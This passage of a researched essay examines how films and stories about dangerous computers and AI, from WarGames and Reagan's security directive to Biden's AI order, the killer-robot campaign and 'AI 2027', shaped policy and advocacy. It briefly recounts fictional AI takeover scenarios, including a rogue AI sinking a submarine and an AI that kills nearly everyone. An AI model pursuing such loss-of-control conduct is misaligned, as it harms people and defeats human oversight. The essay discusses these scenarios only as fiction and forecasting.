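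Across surveys and interviews, most people don't take the films literally. Fewer than one in five of Nader and colleagues' respondents thought AI could take over the world, and hardly any of the students expected events to unfold as they do in the films. People with firsthand or factual knowledge of AI also drew less on fiction. Students who had used ChatGPT relied less on films, and Americans who followed technology news were less likely to name a fictional AI.

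The common survey question of whether people get information from entertainment probably misses much of its influence. In the interviews, seven of the eight students who denied that science fiction influenced them had already used it to explain their ideas. Researchers could instead ask a large sample to write a few sentences about a good future with AI and a few about a bad one, in random order, and compare how detailed they are. That would measure the imagination gap in a whole population, and asking the same people about batteries would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

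## Cases in which fiction reached policy and campaigns

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if the right person watches it. On 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. In September 1984 he signed a directive on computer security that people often credit to the film.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the fullest account in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). He writes that Reagan met his national-security advisers and 16 members of Congress the following Wednesday to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. Reagan put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*, and described the plot in detail when nobody had. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later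 Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145.

Other documents confirm parts of this. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), an official log of his movements, lists the screening on 4 June and a meeting with congressional leaders about arms control on 8 June, but doesn't record what anyone said. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991) also has Reagan telling the plot to congressmen, and quotes him marvelling that the young man "had tied into NORAD", the command that watches for missile attacks. But it puts the meeting two days after the screening, when the log shows no such meeting, and doesn't mention Vessey or a directive. The Vessey story would have fitted well in an article about how much Reagan relied on films, but perhaps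 its writer hadn't heard it. Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library, but he was writing more than thirty years after the events and had a book on the subject coming out.

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that weekend mentions horse riding, a thunderstorm and a recipe for steak, but not *WarGames*. That October, after watching *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, he wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". The omission of *WarGames* is weak evidence that it affected him less at the time.

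Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, remembers Nancy Reagan being the first to ask whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, but he meant a trick in the film for making free calls from a payphone. Weinberg told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that films didn't shape Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. In The Washington Times (2018), however, he called *WarGames* the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking in the White House, saying it reinforced his existing fear of an accidental launch. Weinberg has written a book about these film nights and is loyal to Reagan, so he has reasons both to make the evenings sound important and to deny that Hollywood ran foreign policy.

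### Would the directive have happened anyway?

Officials had been working on the problem for years before Reagan asked his question.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warns that skilled outsiders could break into networked computers |
| September 1976 | The White House extends communications security to defence contractors and orders planning for other private institutions |
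| September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a computer-crime bill |
| June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| September–October 1983 | Another House subcommittee holds three days of hearings on computer security |
| September 1984 | Reagan signs the directive |

The Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) documents the 1976 order, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) documents the 1982 hearing. Reagan's directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), also replaced an earlier one, PD-24, and continued the programmes begun under it. The main change was that it covered computers as well as telecommunications because, according to its opening paragraph, the two technologies were merging. The released text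 does not mention any film.

The government would probably have produced a similar directive without *WarGames*, but perhaps later and with less attention from the president. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and later wrote most of the directive, already knew, according to Kaplan, that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems and that others could do the same to the United States. Reagan's question gave officials a reason to present him with an answer they already had.

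Some of that answer had already reached the film's screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. They had asked Ware whether a teenager could really get into NORAD's computer, which Ware had helped to design. Ware said it was possible because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a connection open. He was also a friend of Latham's. The Reagans had been regular dinner guests of Lasker's parents, and Lasker rang Nancy Reagan's office to arrange the Camp David screening. A film whose writers had no expert adviser and no connection to the Reagans might have been equally popular but never reached the president.

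David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it the "WarGames Effect" when experts use a film to get officials to take a danger seriously. He told MEL that scientists who advised on the 1998 asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth.

People also took different warnings from *WarGames*. Reagan, by Weinberg's account, thought about accidental nuclear war, while the Pentagon thought about hackers. General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD when the writers visited, liked the film's message that people should stay in charge of nuclear decisions, because the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by removing people. The directive covers interception and unauthorised access but not how much to let a computer decide, which is the part of the film closest to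 the problem of controlling AI.

David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was the main model for the film's hero, goes further than Kaplan. He believes the film led both superpowers to disconnect weapons systems and put more people in charge of them. In its introduction, MEL thanks the film's star, Matthew Broderick, for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. Neither Lewis nor MEL offers evidence for these claims.

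The evidence that the film affected Congress is better. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL that committees watched clips during hearings and described them as realistic, and that these debates led to the first federal laws against hacking. But one of those laws developed from a bill that the House was already discussing nine months before the film came out. The film may also have drawn attention to the wrong people. In April 1984, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* concluded that the media consistently focused on hackers, while the greatest threat came from staff authorized to use the computers.

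Reagan's directive put the NSA, which was barred from spying on Americans, in charge of protecting computers across government and business. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, got a law through Congress that overrode parts of it.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David. It was *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

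Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, citing the same remark from Reed. Reed claimed less than that, because the first half of his sentence implies that Biden was already worried.

Most of Boak and O'Brien's article is about other influences. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet discussed it at two more. Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. The order's rules on labelling AI-generated content follow directly from those demonstrations. The order also required leading developers to give the government their safety test results. That would be the natural response to a machine like the Entity, but the White House had been working on testing before the film came out.

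*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, gives the sequence of events. In October 2022 the White House published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights. In spring 2023 Reed met three experts from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped set up, and became more convinced that AI would make it hard to tell what was real. In May the White House asked the heads of four AI companies to propose rules, and in July, the month *Dead Reckoning* reached cinemas, it announced voluntary commitments that included outside testing. Reed, who led the work on the order, said that voice cloning kept him up at night.

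Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order if he had watched something else that weekend. The film might have made him push his staff a little harder, but nobody can measure that. Reed told the story to a reporter while the White House was promoting the order, and a story about the president and Tom Cruise was good publicity. People also remember it because it is easier to retell than an account of the two cabinet meetings about AI.

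### Killer robots and the people who campaign against them

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking to ban autonomous weapons, often assume that its members have watched too many films. Carpenter collected examples from around the time of a United Nations meeting on the weapons in May 2014. An NBC News writer asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" could hold back technology that might save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

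According to Good Authority, campaigners at that meeting gave delegates from 87 countries legal, moral and practical arguments for "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. The press illustrated its reports with pictures of Terminators. In this case, at least, journalists and opponents seem to have brought up the films more than the campaigners they blamed for doing so.

Carpenter interviewed leading members of the campaign against killer robots and observed its main events. Her *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) found little evidence for critics' assumption that stories about such robots had moved campaigners to join. Fiction did make conversation easier between communities with little shared vocabulary, such as lawyers, engineers and diplomats, because everyone knew the same fictional robots. It also affected how campaigners presented themselves, since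 they had to show serious people that they weren't talking about a film.

Interviews are an imperfect way to show that science fiction didn't inspire the campaign against autonomous weapons, since most of the Budapest students who denied its influence had just been using it. But Carpenter also watched what campaigners did, and the movement's history supports her. Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's founders, had already campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs without a famous film about either. It would probably have opposed autonomous weapons even without *The Terminator*.

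The campaign did make some use of films. In 2014 Mary Wareham, who coordinated the coalition, published a post about that year's *Robocop* remake titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". The campaigners also chose the name "killer robots", which made no significant difference to public opinion in the experiments described earlier. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that the campaign was too alarmist and point out that after a decade there was still no international ban. The lack of a ban doesn't establish that alarm was the reason, because governments developing such weapons had strong motives to refuse whatever tone the campaigners took.

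### A contest for frightening stories

While Kirby's scientists influenced other people's films, the Future of Life Institute paid for new ones through its contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, which *Writing Doom* won. The contest offered five prizes of $10,000 each, and entries could take almost any form, including videos, games and graphic novels. Entrants had to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?"

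The institute said openly in its brief that humanity "should expect to lose control by default" if it builds agents more capable than people in every way. The institute is a campaigning organisation and wanted entries that would persuade people. Its reading list still had three sceptical pieces, including Zador and LeCun's "Don't Fear the Terminator", so that entrants could answer objections their audience might have. But given the judges' main criterion, an entry that concluded the sceptics were right would have had little chance of winning.

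The brief also shows how a campaigner can choose among accurate numbers. To show that superintelligence might come soon, it cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2027. In the same survey, the estimated chance did not reach 50% until 2047. A story built around the first figure will feel much more urgent than one built around the second.

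The institute's second criterion was scientific accuracy, on the grounds that an unrealistic story is unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously. *WarGames* is a good example of a realistic story, as Vessey's staff could confirm its premise within a week. If Reagan had asked about *The Terminator*, Vessey would presumably have told him that its premise was unrealistic, and the discussion would have ended.

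### "AI 2027" and its most powerful reader

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AIs take over the work of designing better ones. L.B. Deyo borrowed the company's name for *Oversight*. Late in 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, a committee votes to keep racing against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and regains control of its AI, and a small group of people ends up holding enormous power.

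AI 2027 presents its story as an attempt to describe concretely what its team expects. The team consulted more than a hundred people and ran about 25 exercises in which participants played governments and companies. But the team also wants to change what governments do, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Yudkowsky's objection to stories as evidence applies here too, because readers probably remember the story's exact months better than the range of dates in a separate forecast.

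J.D. Vance, the vice president of the United States, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the danger became serious enough. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. The committee in the scenario faces the same dilemma, and Vance sounded closer to the members who vote to race. His worry about China was common in Washington long before "AI 2027" appeared, so the interview is good evidence that he read it, but not that it changed his mind.

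Many more people encountered the scenario through a video. In July 2025 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which regards AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, released a documentary-style retelling on YouTube that received several million views within months. That count includes repeat views and people who left after a few minutes.

### What a view costs and what it is worth

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the value for money of AI-safety video makers in 2025. They estimated the minutes people spent watching, multiplied them by their own scores for the quality of the audience, the accuracy of the message and how far they agreed with it, then divided by cost to get "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" per dollar. This is better than counting views, but a video scores highly if people watch it for a long time, whether or not they learn anything. The scores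 are also personal judgments, and two equally careful people could differ severalfold. Chen co-founded Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects of this kind, so he knows the field well and has a stake in it.

Suppose someone spends $20,000 making and promoting a short film that 200,000 different people watch. In this invented example, the film costs 10 cents per viewer, but the cost per person persuaded would be much higher if only a small share of viewers changed their minds.

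| Who counts | Assumption | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who starts the film | – | 200,000 | $0.10 |
| Those who finish it | One in three | 66,667 | $0.30 |
| Those who were new to the subject | 40% of finishers | 26,667 | $0.75 |
| Those who change their view of a policy | 5% of newcomers | 1,333 | $15 |
| Those who still hold the new view months later | Half | 667 | $30 |

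If only one newcomer in a hundred changed her mind, the last figure would be $150. A film-maker can look up the information for the first two rows, but the last two need a randomized trial of a kind nobody seems to have run yet. Funders who compare projects by cost per view are therefore comparing only what is easy to measure.

The table also gives every viewer equal weight. Reagan was one of millions of viewers in June 1983, and Lasker reached him with a phone call. A campaigner might achieve more by getting a film to twenty influential officials than to another 200,000 members of the public, although the Biden and Vance cases suggest that officials who watch or read such a story may already have made up their minds.

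### Do such stories distort policy?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks officials should ignore these films. It favours policies that speed up innovation, and its funders include technology companies. ITIF's *Policymakers, Don’t Take Your Clues from “Techno-pocalypse” Movies* (2016) cites a senator who brought up *Armageddon* at a 2013 hearing about threats from space. It argues that fixating on doomsday plots could lead to restrictive rules and make it harder to win support for AI research.

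The *Armageddon* example is weak, because an expert told the senator at the same hearing that the film was wrong about how to deal with an asteroid. ITIF doesn't name any law that a film made worse. Its account of fiction isn't very reliable either, since it praises *Star Wars* for never showing robots with a will of their own, though R2-D2 has one. In 2016 ITIF could reasonably have thought that AI was nowhere near what films depicted, but the incidents of 2026 make that view much harder to maintain.

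The history of *WarGames* supports ITIF's worry better than ITIF's own example does. Congress watched clips of a teenage hacker although dishonest staff were the larger danger, and Reagan's directive gave the NSA more power than Congress would accept. The film was only partly responsible, since Latham had his own reasons for wanting the NSA in charge. A film can probably get a subject onto a president's agenda without helping anyone choose the right policy. For AI, the equivalent mistake might be a law aimed at a machine that hates people, which would do little about a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal.

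Suzy Shepherd worries less about bad laws than about gloomy films that leave people too discouraged to act. She says the usual remedy, showing how good the future could be, does almost nothing for her, though Vicsek and Pinter want something similar. She hopes to make an exciting story about prevention next. *WarGames* comes closer to that, because its heroes avert the war and the audience leaves feeling that somebody could fix the problem.

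She also finds it hard to tell how her films affect people, especially those who know little about AI. When she released *Seat at the Table*, she asked viewers to show it to someone like that and, if possible, tell her how that person responded.
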